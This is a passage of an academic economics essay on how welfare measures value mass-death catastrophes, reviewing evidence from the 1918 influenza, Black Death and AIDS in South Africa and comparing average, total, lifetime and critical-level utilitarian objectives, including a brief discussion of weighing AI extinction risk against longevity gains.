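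With a capital share of one-third, the inherited-capital mechanism predicts that the death of 2.1 percent of the population would raise output per head by 0.7 percent, rather than lower it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because influenza killed unusually many people between 15 and 44, so the workforce shrank more than the population did. But even if every victim had been a worker, and workers made up half the population, output per head would have fallen by only about 0.7 percent. The rest of the estimated 6 percent fall must have other causes, such as illness among survivors, disrupted trade or lower spending.

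The estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 percent to one of more than 11 percent, and the data cannot show whether the loss was temporary or permanent. A brief loss would matter little to a patient planner. The war's effects are easier to trace, and about half of the decline in GDP per head that it caused was permanent.

Brainerd and Siegler compared influenza and pneumonia deaths in 30 American states in 1918 and 1919 with each state's growth in real income per head from 1919–21 to 1930. After allowing for differences in initial income, population density, schooling, farming and other factors, they found that one more death per thousand people was associated with at least 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year.

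The estimated effect is probably too large to be evidence that deaths enrich survivors through more capital per person. One death per thousand leaves each survivor with 0.1 percent more capital, which should raise output per head by about 0.03 percent. The estimated extra growth totals 1.5 percent over ten years, more than 40 times as much. The timing also doesn't fit the Solow model, in which incomes jump when people die and then grow more slowly than usual.

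Brainerd and Siegler suggest a simpler explanation, that the states with the most deaths may have started the 1920s in a deeper slump and then returned to their normal path. They could not test this because their income figures begin just after the epidemic and they had none from just before it. If so, their result fits the fall in output that Barro and colleagues found, and both studies describe a temporary loss followed by a recovery.

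The evidence conflicts for India, where influenza killed about 5 percent of the population. GDP per head fell by 14.6 percent between 1916 and 1918, close to the fall predicted from Barro and colleagues' estimates. But the economist Theodore Schultz calculated that farming lost 8 percent of its workers and only 3.3 percent of its output, so output per farm worker rose by about 5 percent. Land per worker had increased, as it had in medieval England. A comparison of 13 Indian provinces found no relation between the size of the population loss and changes in the area sown per person.

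### Young's simulation of AIDS in South Africa

AIDS kills more slowly than influenza or plague, which gives an economy time to adjust, but it kills mainly adults with children to raise. By 2000, a quarter of pregnant women tested in South African clinics carried HIV. Young simulated how the epidemic would change South African living standards over the following 150 years.

The simulation combines a Solow economy with a model of family decisions. People save 17.5 percent of output, labour receives 62 percent of income, and technology does not improve. Families decide how much to work, how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. Young used two household surveys from the 1990s to estimate how families make these decisions. When wages rise by 1 percent, women work 0.44 percent more and have about 0.35 percent fewer children, and the children get more education.

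AIDS affects future incomes in two opposing ways. Young's main simulation assumes that children stop school for good when their parents die, so orphans born after 2005 get only a fifth of the schooling of other children. He chose this as a worst case. In the South African survey data, losing both parents reduced completed schooling by only about a tenth. Poorly educated orphans earn less, have more children and educate them less, which passes the damage on to later generations.

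Lower fertility, by contrast, raises wages. People who fear infection have less unprotected sex, and infected women conceive less often. Young's estimate implies that a community in which a quarter of adults are infected has about a third fewer births. Deaths and missing births make labour scarce, and by 2040 the wage for a given amount of skill is 11 percent higher than it would have been without the epidemic. Higher wages then reduce fertility further.

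For about 50 years, output per head in the main simulation is higher than it would have been without AIDS, and later it is slightly lower. Young measures living standards as consumption per head minus the burden of working for it, and summarises such paths by the permanent change in living standards that would result if the country adjusted its saving to spread gains and losses evenly over time.

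| Assumptions | Permanent change in living standards |
|---|---|
| Orphans complete their schooling | +6.6% |
| Orphans' schooling ends when their parents die | +5.6% |
| Orphans' schooling ends, and families do not respond to higher wages | +4.3% |
| Orphans' schooling ends, families do not respond to higher wages, and HIV does not reduce fertility | −3.0% |

The extra resources would also be enough to treat the sick. Young calculates that South Africa could spend $8,800 a year on each AIDS patient and still give everyone else the living standards they would have had without the epidemic. Generic drugs then cost less than $300 a year.

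Young calls AIDS a tragedy in the paper's subtitle. The simulated epidemic kills 18 million people, and Young rejects outcomes per head as a way to judge these deaths, calling the focus on them "a particularly calloused notion of 'welfare'". Young claims that the epidemic is a humanitarian disaster but not an economic one, in the sense that survivors and their descendants can consume more. Young adds that economists who had long described rapid population growth as a burden on poor countries could not consistently call its reversal an economic disaster.

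The last row of the table is the most relevant to the assumption that survivors of mass death are richer. If HIV kills adults but does not reduce births, living standards fall, even though each surviving worker has more capital. AIDS kills working adults and leaves the children they supported, so each remaining worker has to support more dependants from the start, and later the country has large generations with little education. The gain in living standards that Young finds therefore comes more from the fall in births than from the deaths of adults. The population would have reached 110 million by 2050 without the epidemic, but with it stays below 50 million for almost half a century.

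### Skills, schooling and birth rates

In Bell and colleagues' model, parents pass skills on to their children, so the damage depends on how many parents die. In 1990, a 20-year-old man had an 11 percent chance of dying before he turned 40, and a 20-year-old woman had a 4 percent chance. In the forecasts that Bell and colleagues use for 2010, these chances rise to 36 percent for men and 54 percent for women.

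In Young's model, orphans lose schooling but not what their parents would have taught them at home. Young objects that pessimistic studies, including earlier work by Bell and colleagues, ignore the effect on fertility.

Early data on school enrolment gave Young's argument some support. Between 1995 and 2003, the share of South African children aged 7 to 15 who had lost their mothers rose from about 3 to 6 percent, yet 97 percent of the age group were in school in both years. Enrolment among those aged 16 to 20 fell from 76 to 72 percent. These figures cover only the first years of heavy mortality, and the damage that Bell and colleagues describe would take decades to appear. The figures also measure only attendance, not how much children learn from the surviving adults.

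Early death also makes education a worse investment, because people have fewer years to use it. Jamison, Sachs and Wang (2001) calculate in *The Effect of the AIDS Epidemic on Economic Welfare in Sub-Saharan Africa* that AIDS cut the annual return on the last years of secondary school in Botswana from about 4 percent to less than 2 percent. Young replies to such arguments that South African teenagers stayed in school even though their life expectancy had dropped by 12 years.

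The fertility estimate is the weaker part of Young's case because it depends on how one allows for the decline in births that was already under way. Young tried several ways, and his estimates of how much an infection rate of 25 percent reduces births range from a sixth to a half. South Africa's 2001 census counted fewer young children than teenagers, as one would expect if births had dropped, but Young warns that censuses there tend to miss young children and are hard to compare because their methods changed.

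If the fertility effect is small, most of Young's gain disappears. A loss of 3 percent does not necessarily follow, because that estimate also assumes that every orphan leaves school for good and that families do not respond to higher wages. With milder assumptions about orphans, the result could be close to zero. South Africa's later growth is not a direct test, because the simulation describes an epidemic in which almost nobody receives treatment.

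### Putting a price on the deaths

Jamison and colleagues used a different measure of welfare for the same epidemic. They added the value of changes in mortality to the change in income, because income per head stays the same when income and population fall in the same proportion.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life range from about 75 to more than 180 times annual income per head. Jamison and colleagues use 100. At that value, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in an adult's yearly risk of death is equivalent to losing 10 percent of income per head. In sub-Saharan Africa the yearly death rate among adults rose by about 0.35 percentage points between 1990 and 2000, and adults made up roughly half the population. Averaged over the whole population, the loss was equivalent to about 17 percent of income per head by 2000.

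Income per head in the region fell by 0.9 percent a year in the 1990s. Counting the higher death rate takes off another 1.7 percentage points, so welfare fell by 2.6 percent a year. In the five eastern and southern African countries that Jamison and colleagues examine more closely, including Botswana, welfare fell by 5 to 8 percent a year between 1985 and 2000. In the decades before AIDS spread, falling mortality added 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points a year to welfare growth in those countries, and welfare clearly rose in Malawi even though income per head fell slightly.

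They also show that income per head leaves out the earnings a young person can expect to lose by dying early. A 22-year-old man in Botswana with 12 years of schooling could expect to earn about 101 times the country's annual income per head over his life without AIDS, but 61 times with it, because he would probably die sooner. Both calculations assume the same pay in any year he is alive.

If each death is valued at 100 years of average income, the 18 million deaths in Young's simulation amount to a loss of 1.8 billion years of income. A permanent rise of 5.6 percent in the living standards of 50 million people is worth at most 2.8 million years of income annually, so it would take more than 600 years to offset the deaths, even without discounting. Some of the victims are children, and Jamison and colleagues mention a few estimates that value an infant's death at 25 to 50 percent of an adult's.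 Halving the value of every death would still mean that the gain took more than 300 years to offset the loss. Even under all of Young's assumptions about schooling and fertility, the epidemic raises living standards per head by a few percent but causes an enormous loss once the deaths are counted.

### From these epidemics to half of a modern economy

Of these epidemics, only the Black Death killed people on the scale of the example, and it struck an economy in which about one person in ten lived in a town. David Weil and Joshua Wilde, cited by Jedwab and colleagues, estimate that poor countries today would be 26 percent richer per head with half their population. This assumes that 30 percent of income comes from land and other natural resources and that capital shrinks along with the population. If that share were 10 percent, as it might be in a richer country, the same formula would give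 a gain of only 8 percent.

The formula also assumes that the survivors can still do everything people did before. That was roughly true of a village that lost half its farmers. A modern economy relies on specialists who depend on one another, and the death of a random half of them could stop production wherever the remaining workers could not replace those who died. Voigtländer and Voth think that epidemics and wars reduce incomes today, unlike in early modern Europe, mainly because skills have become much more important.

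The influenza evidence suggests that disruption outweighs the benefit of extra capital per survivor, but this result cannot be extrapolated to much higher death rates. If every 1 percent of deaths reduced output per head by 3 percent, output would reach zero once a third of the population had died. The relationship must change well before that point, but the 1918 data do not show how, because no country in them lost more than 6 percent of its people.

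AIDS is a poor guide for other reasons. It spread over decades, so firms and schools had time to train replacements, and the affected countries could buy medicines and machinery from places with few deaths. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed half of humanity within a year would have neither advantage.

Survivors' consumption could therefore rise or fall, and this determines whether the catastrophe counts as a gain or a loss under the average objective. In the example with 100 people, average utility rises from 6 to 6.41 if the 50 survivors' consumption increases by half, and falls to 5.31 if their consumption halves. Total utility falls from 600 to 320 in the first case and to 265 in the second.

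## Averages over survivors, over those alive beforehand and over all lives

"Average welfare" has a clear meaning when everyone lives to the same age, but when a catastrophe kills part of the population, the average depends on whether one divides by the number of survivors, the number of people alive beforehand, or the number of people who ever live. The death of half the population can raise the average under one definition and halve it under another.

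Comparing these averages requires adding lifespans to the example with 100 people. Suppose they are all the same age and, without the catastrophe, would each live for 80 years at a utility of 6 a year. The catastrophe kills half of them at age 40. The others inherit the capital and live for 40 more years at a utility of 6.23 a year. For simplicity, there is no discounting and the survivors' gain does not fade.

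### Three denominators

The average objective in growth models takes the average over the people alive at each date and then adds up the dates:

Σₜ (1/N(t)) Σᵢ uᵢ(t),

where i runs over the people alive at date t. In the example, the yearly average rises from 6 to 6.23 when half the people die. The dead drop out of both the sum and the number that divides it, so their deaths do not lower the score.

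One can instead keep dividing by N₀, the number of people alive just before the catastrophe, and give the dead a utility of zero:

(1/N₀) Σᵢ uᵢ(t),

where i runs over everyone alive beforehand. This prior-population average falls from 6 to (50 × 6.23 + 50 × 0)/100, or about 3.1.

The lifetime average adds up each person's utility over a whole life, Uᵢ, and divides by the number of people who ever live, M:

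(1/M) Σᵢ Uᵢ.

Without the catastrophe, each of the 100 people would have had a lifetime utility of 480. Those who die at 40 have 240, and the survivors have 489. The average over all 100 is 365, which is 24 percent less than 480. If the survivors' gain faded as fast as it does in the Solow model, the average would fall by 24.5 percent.

| Measure | Divides by | Without the catastrophe | With the catastrophe |
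|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective, per year | people alive at each date | 6 | 6.23 |
| Prior-population average, per year | people alive beforehand | 6 | 3.1 |
| Lifetime average | everyone who ever lives | 480 | 365 |

Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, pointed out that the order of the steps matters when a theory averages. Averaging over the people alive at each moment and then summing gives a different theory from summing within each life and then averaging over lives, whereas total happiness is the same whether one first adds up each life or each year. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. Killing that person raises the average at every later moment, so the first theory favours it. The average over lives falls, because the victim's life still counts and now contains less happiness.

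This result depends on summing utility within each life. Hurka also describes a theory that averages utility per year within each life and then averages over lives. In the example, the victims average 6 and the survivors 6.12, so the overall average rises to 6.06, and the theory again counts early death as harmless.

In a 1983 passage quoted in *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), Hurka later replied to the objection about killing that a moral theory also needs constraints against taking the lives of existing people. Such constraints would stop a planner from causing a plague but would not determine how much to spend on preventing a natural one, so the score still matters for that decision.

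In *Climate change and optimum population*, Greaves (2017) calls the average objective "instantaneous averagism" and objects that it violates the Pareto principle, by which a change that is better for someone and worse for nobody is an improvement. The violation arises because a year of someone's life counts for more when fewer people are alive. Suppose that one of the eventual survivors gives up 1 unit of utility in the year before the catastrophe and gets back 0.6 units in the year after it. The average falls by 0.01 in the first year, when 100 people are alive, and rises by 0.012 in the second, when only 50 are. The objective therefore rises, although this person is worse off and nobody else has gained.

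It is often unclear which average an economic model uses. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) notes that a period's utility may represent the experiences of everyone alive in it or the lifetime welfare of a generation. The two readings rank outcomes alike when population is constant and lifespans are equal, but can rank them differently when people die early.

Growiec and Prettner call their average objective "time-indexed average utilitarianism" and cite Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023). But Grill rejects averaging the momentary welfare of people alive at each date, because early deaths can raise that average. Grill instead averages the lifetime welfare of people born in the same year, then adds up the averages for all birth years. All 100 people in the example were born in the same year, so their average falls by 24 percent, as the lifetime average does.

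### A person's chance of dying

Suppose people know before the catastrophe that half of them will die, but not who. Each person then has a one-half chance of a utility of 6.23 and a one-half chance of zero, so their expected utility is about 3.1, the same as the prior-population average. A self-interested person would therefore regard the catastrophe as a disaster, even though the average objective rises.

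The prior-population average also ranks outcomes for existing people in the same order as the total objective, because it is their total utility divided by N₀, which is the same whatever happens later. The average objective can rank them differently because its denominator shrinks with every death.

Total welfare and the prior-population average agree only about existing people. If the survivors have more children, total welfare rises but the prior-population average does not, because the children were not alive beforehand. The total objective also includes the welfare lost because some descendants are never born. In the example, existing people lose about 11,500 units of utility over the rest of their lives. If the next generation is half as large as it would have been and has the old utility of 6, the total objective includes a further loss of 24,000 units.

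When the catastrophe is only possible, one can calculate expected utility in the same way. Suppose it has probability p and would kill a random fraction ψ of the population. Each person's risk of dying in it is pψ. With c as consumption today and c′ as the survivors' consumption, expected utility per year afterwards is

(1 − p)u(c) + p(1 − ψ)u(c′).

If survivors' consumption does not change, this simplifies to (1 − pψ)u(c), and only the product of p and ψ matters. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies, a 2 percent chance that half of humanity dies, and the certain death of one person in a hundred then all have the same expected loss. Jones's equivalence between a partial loss and a risk of extinction rests on this calculation. If survivors become richer, the 2 percent chance of losing half has a smaller expected loss than the 1 percent chance of losing everyone, by 4 percent with the numbers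 in the example.

A 1 percent chance of losing half the population lowers each person's expected utility by 0.029 a year. To avoid it, people in the example would give up as much as 2.8 percent of their consumption for the rest of their lives. Under the average objective, the same 1 percent chance raises welfare as much as a 0.2 percent rise in everyone's consumption would. The expected-utility calculation is closer to the wage evidence on the value of a life, which also concerns risks that people take themselves.

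Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it judges outcomes by what they do for particular people. One such view counts only people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses it to weigh the risks of developing AI far more capable than humans against the possibility that such AI would cure ageing. The simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy rises as long as

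(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97 percent.

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that one could also read this probability as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to the certain death of a random 97 percent, because in both cases each person can expect 42 more years of life. In this simple model, someone who finds the certain death of 97 percent unacceptable has the same reason to reject the gamble. Bostrom also presents models with discounting, diminishing returns to extra years and priority for the worse off, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

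The average objective, by contrast, gives no value to longer lives. If everyone lived for 160 years instead of 80, at a utility of 6 throughout, the average over people alive at each date would still be 6. An early death likewise does not lower this average.

Growiec and Prettner give a reason to doubt that a personal risk of death is equivalent to a risk to the whole species. People may accept a greater risk to themselves than humanity should accept to its existence, because births can replace individuals but not an extinct species. Counting only existing people leaves out this difference, except where those people care about what happens after they die.

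### When later generations are richer

The lifetime average counts early deaths as losses, but it gives no weight to the number of later lives. If the catastrophe makes enough later people richer, their higher utility can outweigh the shortened lives. This is unlikely where the survivors' gain fades, but it can happen in a fully automated economy, where the gain lasts.

Suppose that, in such an economy, each later generation would have 100 people with a lifetime utility of 480 without the catastrophe. After the catastrophe, each has 50 people with a utility of 6.69 a year, or 535 over a lifetime. The generation that suffers the catastrophe has an average lifetime utility of 374. With three later generations, the lifetime average over everyone is 471, which is below 480. With four, it is 482. The average approaches 535 as more generations follow, so the death of half the population is, by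 this measure, an improvement of nearly 12 percent in the long run.

This calculation assumes that the population stays at half its old size and that income does not depend on how many people look for new ideas.

Under the lifetime average, whether the catastrophe counts as an improvement also depends on people who died long ago. Add to the example 400 earlier people who each had a lifetime utility of 240. They lower the average more with the catastrophe than without it, because fewer well-off people come after them. It now takes 18 later generations, instead of four, for the catastrophe to count as an improvement, although nothing has changed for present or future people. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because discoveries about the lives of ancient Egyptians could determine whether it is good to have a child today.

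Grill's average by year of birth avoids that dependence on the distant past because each generation's average is calculated separately. A small generation counts as much as a large one, which gives the later generations in the automated economy even more influence. The catastrophe lowers the first generation's average by 106, from 480 to 374, while each later generation's average rises by 55, so the gains to two later generations are enough to outweigh the deaths.

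But Grill would not apply the formula to the victims. Grill holds that averaging is suitable only for future lives that are worth living, while the welfare of existing people matters in itself, however many others there are. The deaths would therefore still be a loss, which one would have to weigh against the gains to later generations. Grill leaves the theory of how to weigh them to further work.

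Using birth years is also necessary to keep early deaths from counting as gains. Grill imagines two people, one of whom lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with a welfare of 48. Averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year and adding up the yearly averages gives a score of 5,600 if both live to 80 and 5,730 if the second person dies at 70. The earlier death raises the score because the worse-off person lowers the average for ten fewer years. A person's birth year does not depend on when they die, so an earlier death can affect Grill's score only by making that person's life worse.

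Tarsney and colleagues show that average welfare by birth year can rise even when everyone is worse off. In their example, an early generation has two people, with lifetime welfares of 21 and 31, and a later generation has one person, with 11. The averages are 26 and 11. If the person with 21 is born into the later generation instead, and everyone loses 1 unit, the early generation has one person with 30 and the later generation has two people with 10 and 20. The averages rise to 30 and 15, but the total and the average over all lives both fall.

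### When the poorest die

If the people who die in a catastrophe are poorer than average, average welfare among survivors is higher than the average beforehand, even if no survivor gains anything. This composition effect is separate from the effect of inherited capital.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people have a utility of 5 a year and the other 50 have 7, for an average of 6. If the poorer half die and the survivors' consumption stays the same, the average over people alive rises to 7, even though no one's utility has risen. That increase is more than four times the 0.23 that inherited capital adds in the original example. The prior-population average falls to 3.5. If the poorer half die at 40 and everyone would otherwise live to 80, the lifetime average falls from 480 to 380.

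Greaves uses an example to show that maximizing average well-being can favor the deaths of people whose lives are very good. In the example, there are always people at each level of well-being from 100 to 110, and all of these levels represent very good lives. The average would be highest if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible. With equal numbers at each level, ten out of every eleven people would die to raise the average from 105 to 110, and the survivors would be no better off.

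Conversely, the average can fall even though every survivor gains. In the example with utilities of 5 and 7, suppose that the richer half die and each survivor's consumption then rises by 26 percent. The survivors' utility increases from 5 to 5.23, but the average falls from 6 to 5.23, so the catastrophe is a loss under the average objective. The prior-population average falls to 2.6, a larger fall than when the poorer half die, because the richer people had more utility to lose. The total objective also gives a larger loss when the richer half die, and one may reasonably object to valuing a rich person's life more highly than a poor person's.

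If an epidemic kills a larger share of the poor than of the rich, output per head can rise without any survivor earning more. This composition effect cannot appear in growth models where everyone has the same consumption, but it matters for historical evidence. Wages for a particular kind of work, such as those of English building craftsmen after the Black Death, are less affected by it. The most direct test of whether survivors gained would compare the same people's incomes before and after the epidemic.

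## Where the zero of utility is set

The total objective counts a death as a loss only if the living have utilities above zero, the value it gives to being dead. When γ is above 1, the CRRA function meets this condition only with a large enough constant ū. In the plain form without the constant,

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

utility is negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, for example, it equals −1/c.

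If the 100 people in the example have this utility function, with γ = 2 and consumption of 1, each has a utility of −1 and the total is −100. If half of them die and the survivors inherit their capital, each survivor's utility rises to −0.79 and the total rises to about −40. Without the inheritance, the total would still rise to −50. The total reaches its maximum, zero, when nobody is left. A number exponent between 0 and 1 leads to the same conclusion, because a smaller population still makes a negative score less negative.

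Changes in the average objective do not depend on where zero is set. In this example, average utility rises by 0.21, from −1 to −0.79. Adding 7 to everyone's utility makes the figures 6 and 6.21, but the rise is still 0.21. Economists who maximize average utility can therefore ignore how good it is to be alive. The prior-population average does depend on this, because it counts the dead at zero.

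### Adding a constant

The simplest remedy is to add the constant. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, did this to explain why health care grew from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argue that as people get richer, they gain less and less from buying more goods, while an extra year of life remains as valuable as before. Many earlier studies of longevity had left out the constant and kept utility positive by assuming that γ was below 1. Under that assumption, v stays at 1/(1−γ), or 5 when γ is 0.8, however rich people become. With a constant, γ can be above 1 and v rises with income.

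Jones used the same function in *Life and Growth*, a model in which research usually raises consumption but occasionally kills the researcher, and again in the model of AI. He notes that zero is an arbitrary number for the utility of death. The constant ū determines the gap in utility between being alive and being dead, which is not arbitrary.

The constant also determines how poor a person must be for life to be no better than death. Utility reaches zero when consumption falls to

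[(γ−1)ū]^(1/(1−γ)).

With γ at 2 and ū at 7, which matches a v of 6, utility is zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Under log utility, the zero is at only about $100. Both figures come from fitting a curve to the choices of people who consume about $40,000 a year and extending it to lower consumption levels, not from asking poor people whether their lives are worth living.

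The extension gives absurd results when γ is 2. According to Jones, living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which implies consumption there of about $800 a year. A person with $800 has a utility of 2.1 under log utility, but −43 when γ is 2. Under the total objective, that person's death would then be a gain large enough to offset the deaths of seven average Americans. This problem doesn't appear in a model where everyone has the same consumption, but a real catastrophe would kill people at all income levels. If v is 6 for Americans, someone on $800 a year has positive utility only when γ is below about 1.2.

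Under the total objective, a death raises welfare if v is below the capital share, even when the person who dies had positive utility. Hall and Jones repeat Sherwin Rosen's point that when v is below 1, mortality becomes "a good rather than a bad". A person with a fixed sum to spend over a lifetime would then prefer fewer years with more consumption in each. The same arithmetic applies to a planner in a fully automated economy, where the capital share is 1. With γ at 2, v is below 1 when consumption is below about $11,400 a year. A person who consumes $8,000 a year has a life better than death, but in a fully automated economy of such people, one more death would raise total welfare.

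### Setting the zero at subsistence

Growiec and Prettner choose the zero directly. Their function is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

which equals zero when c is 1. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies, so nobody who is alive has a negative utility. This function also contains a constant, 1/(γ−1), but its value comes from the subsistence level and not from evidence on what people pay to reduce risks.

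For a given γ, the zero of utility and v determine each other, so a modeller can choose only one of them. Growiec and Prettner's numerical results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. If they measure consumption in dollars a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. The table gives the level of consumption at which utility is zero if v is 6, and the value of v that follows from Growiec and Prettner's zero.

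| γ | Consumption at which utility is zero, if v is 6 today | v today, with Growiec and Prettner's zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 a year | 11 |
| 1.5 | $2,500 a year | 430 |
| 2 | $5,700 a year | 47,000 |

Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 as a realistic value of γ. A year of life is then worth 430 years of consumption, which implies a value of a statistical life of about $690 million for an American with 40 years left to live. The usual estimate is $10 million. Their planner therefore values survival far more highly than people's choices suggest, which helps explain why it accepts so little risk from AI.

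A high v also means that the survivors' inheritance adds almost nothing to their utility. With γ at 2, everyone's utility is already within 0.003 percent of its maximum, so the death of half the population cuts total utility almost exactly in half, though average utility still rises slightly. One more death is a loss if the number exponent is above a threshold, which falls from 0.06 in the original example to less than 0.00001.

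When γ is 2, matching American wages implies that life in poor countries is worse than death, while setting the zero of utility at a very low level of consumption implies that life in America is worth thousands of times what Americans will pay for it. No constant can fix both problems, because they come from the curvature of the utility function. Log utility comes much closer to avoiding both, but it has no upper limit, and most estimates of risk aversion are above the value of 1 that it assumes.

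### Death as a fall in consumption

Martin and Pindyck keep the plain utility function, with its negative utilities, and include the dead in the welfare sum. They treat each death as equivalent to a fall in that person's consumption to a fraction ε of its previous level.

Most people would rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die, so a death must lower utility by more than a 75 percent fall in consumption does. When γ is 2, that fall takes the utility of a person who normally consumes 1 unit from −1 to −4, so the loss from death must be greater than 3. But setting the dead person's consumption to zero would make the loss infinite.

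Martin and Pindyck use the VSL to choose a number between these extremes. If the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, death must reduce utility by s·c·u′(c). With c equal to 1, this loss is simply s. Setting u(1) − u(ε) equal to s gives

ε = [1 + s(γ−1)]^(1/(1−γ)).

Estimates of s average about 7. At that value, ε is 0.125 when γ is 2, so dying is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of one's consumption. When γ is 4, the formula gives an ε of 0.36, although Martin and Pindyck print 0.42.

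Their next step is to find the fall in everyone's consumption that would reduce welfare as much as killing a fraction ψ of the population. This fall is

1 − [1 + sψ(γ−1)]^(1/(1−γ)).

When γ is 2, killing 5 percent of the population is equivalent to a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption, and killing 10 percent is equivalent to a 41 percent fall. The table applies the same formula to larger population losses. Survivors' consumption does not change in any of these cases.

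| Share of population killed | Equivalent fall in everyone's consumption, γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |

In the rows for γ = 2, the equivalent fall in consumption is five times the share killed in the first row but only slightly larger than the share killed in the last. Each death is a loss of 7 units of utility, so the total loss from deaths rises in proportion to their number. The loss from falling consumption grows faster than the fall itself, because people give up less important things first. In Martin and Pindyck (2017), *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, a 10 percent fall in consumption lowers each person's utility by 0.11 units, a 50 percent fall by 1 unit, and an 87.5 percent fall by 7. As deaths increase, each further percentage point of the population killed therefore corresponds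 to a smaller additional fall in consumption.

With γ at 4, killing 80 percent of the population is equivalent to a 62 percent fall in everyone's consumption, so an 80 percent fall in consumption would be worse than the deaths. It would leave people with 20 percent of their former consumption, which is below ε, so under the formula all of them are worse off than if they had died. Martin and Pindyck's method thus has its own zero of utility, at a fraction ε of normal consumption. If s equals v, utility reaches zero at the same level in Jones's function.

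The two methods diverge as people become richer. With a constant in the utility function, v rises with consumption, so a death becomes equivalent to more and more years of consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's model, ε is fixed, so a death remains equivalent to the same percentage fall in consumption and s stays at 7.

Because living people still have negative utilities, births lower welfare in this model. With γ at 2 and consumption at 1, an additional birth lowers total welfare by 1, while a death lowers a person's contribution from −1 to −8. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that faster natural population growth therefore counts as bad, and compare this to the views of some environmentalists. They justify treating deaths differently by pointing to how much societies spend on saving lives. The model counts deaths from catastrophes as losses, but does not give a consistent account of whether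 more people are better.

### Counting only utility above a threshold

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a threshold k from each person's utility before summing. A person with utility k makes no difference to the total, and anyone below k lowers it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, distinguish this threshold from the utility of a neutral life, which they set at zero. A neutral life is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. If k is above zero, a life with utility between zero and k is worth living but lowers the total.

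Setting the threshold k above zero limits how far population size can substitute for quality of life. With k at zero, a large enough population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a small population with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, recommend a threshold above zero to avoid it, and note that a higher threshold makes the best population smaller.

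Suppose a planner divides a fixed output equally and can choose the number of people. Each person's utility is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to that of an American today. When the threshold k is zero, the planner adds people until each consumes only about $270 a year. When k is 3, the planner stops at $5,400, with one-twentieth as many people as when k is zero. When k is 5, each person consumes $40,000, the same as an American today, and with any higher k the planner would choose a population small enough for each person to consume more than that.

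If the planner applies the threshold k to each year of life, the catastrophe counts as an improvement when k is high enough. In the original example, the yearly score changes from 100 × (6 − k) to 50 × (6.23 − k). With k at 3, it falls from 300 to about 162. With k at 5.9, it rises from 10 to about 17. The score rises whenever k is above 5.77, a utility that corresponds to about 80 percent of today's consumption. In a fully automated economy, where survivors' consumption doubles, it rises for any k above 5.31.

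Blackorby and colleagues avoid this result by applying the threshold to whole lives. They write that measuring utility over a lifetime is essential to avoid counterintuitive recommendations about ending lives. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) develops critical-level principles for a setting in which people's lifespans and birth dates can differ. A person who dies early stays in the sum, and the planner subtracts the threshold once per person, however long they live. In the example with lifespans, existing people lose about 11,500 units of lifetime utility in the catastrophe, whatever the threshold is.

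The threshold still affects how the planner counts people who are never born. Suppose that each later generation has 50 people instead of 100, each with a lifetime utility of 480. With a lifetime threshold of 240, the planner counts the 50 missing people in each generation as a loss of 12,000 units, half as much as with a threshold of zero. With a threshold of 500, the planner counts them as a gain of 1,000 units. After 12 generations, the gains would outweigh the loss to the people alive when the catastrophe happens.

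Critical-level theories thus need an argument for a particular threshold, and neither wages nor subsistence provides one. One response is to use a range of thresholds, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga do in *The structure of critical sets*. On a strict version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for every threshold in the range. If the range for a year of life ran from 0 to 5.9, the death of half the population in the example would be neither better nor worse than survival, because the ranking reverses at 5.77.

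Martin and Pindyck mention critical levels, citing Blackorby and colleagues and the philosopher John Broome, but decide against using them. As they describe the method, one finds the lowest consumption that makes life tolerable and measures utility from consumption above that minimum. They see no obvious way to estimate the minimum. They also object that consumption could fall below it, and the model would then need a way to compare that outcome with a fall exactly to the minimum. This last objection applies only if one subtracts the minimum from consumption inside the utility function. Blackorby and colleagues instead subtract a constant k from utility itself, which gives a number at every positive level of consumption.

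### From small risks to mass death

Jones's constant and Martin and Pindyck's ε both depend on the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from people's choices about small risks. A catastrophe that kills half the population exposes everyone to a 1-in-2 chance of death, and we cannot infer from wage data how people would value such a large risk.

Utility functions that fit the same wage data imply different attitudes to large risks of death. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an average American has a utility of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. That person would therefore not accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death for any reward. Under log utility, the same person would accept a 1-in-2 chance in return for about 403 times as much consumption.

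People cannot pay more than they have, even to avoid certain death, but Martin and Pindyck expect that they would pay much more than the VSL. In Martin and Pindyck's conversion, with γ at 2, the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption, while a person would give up at most 87.5 percent of lifetime consumption to avoid certain death. The compensation people would demand to accept a high risk of death is not limited by what they have.

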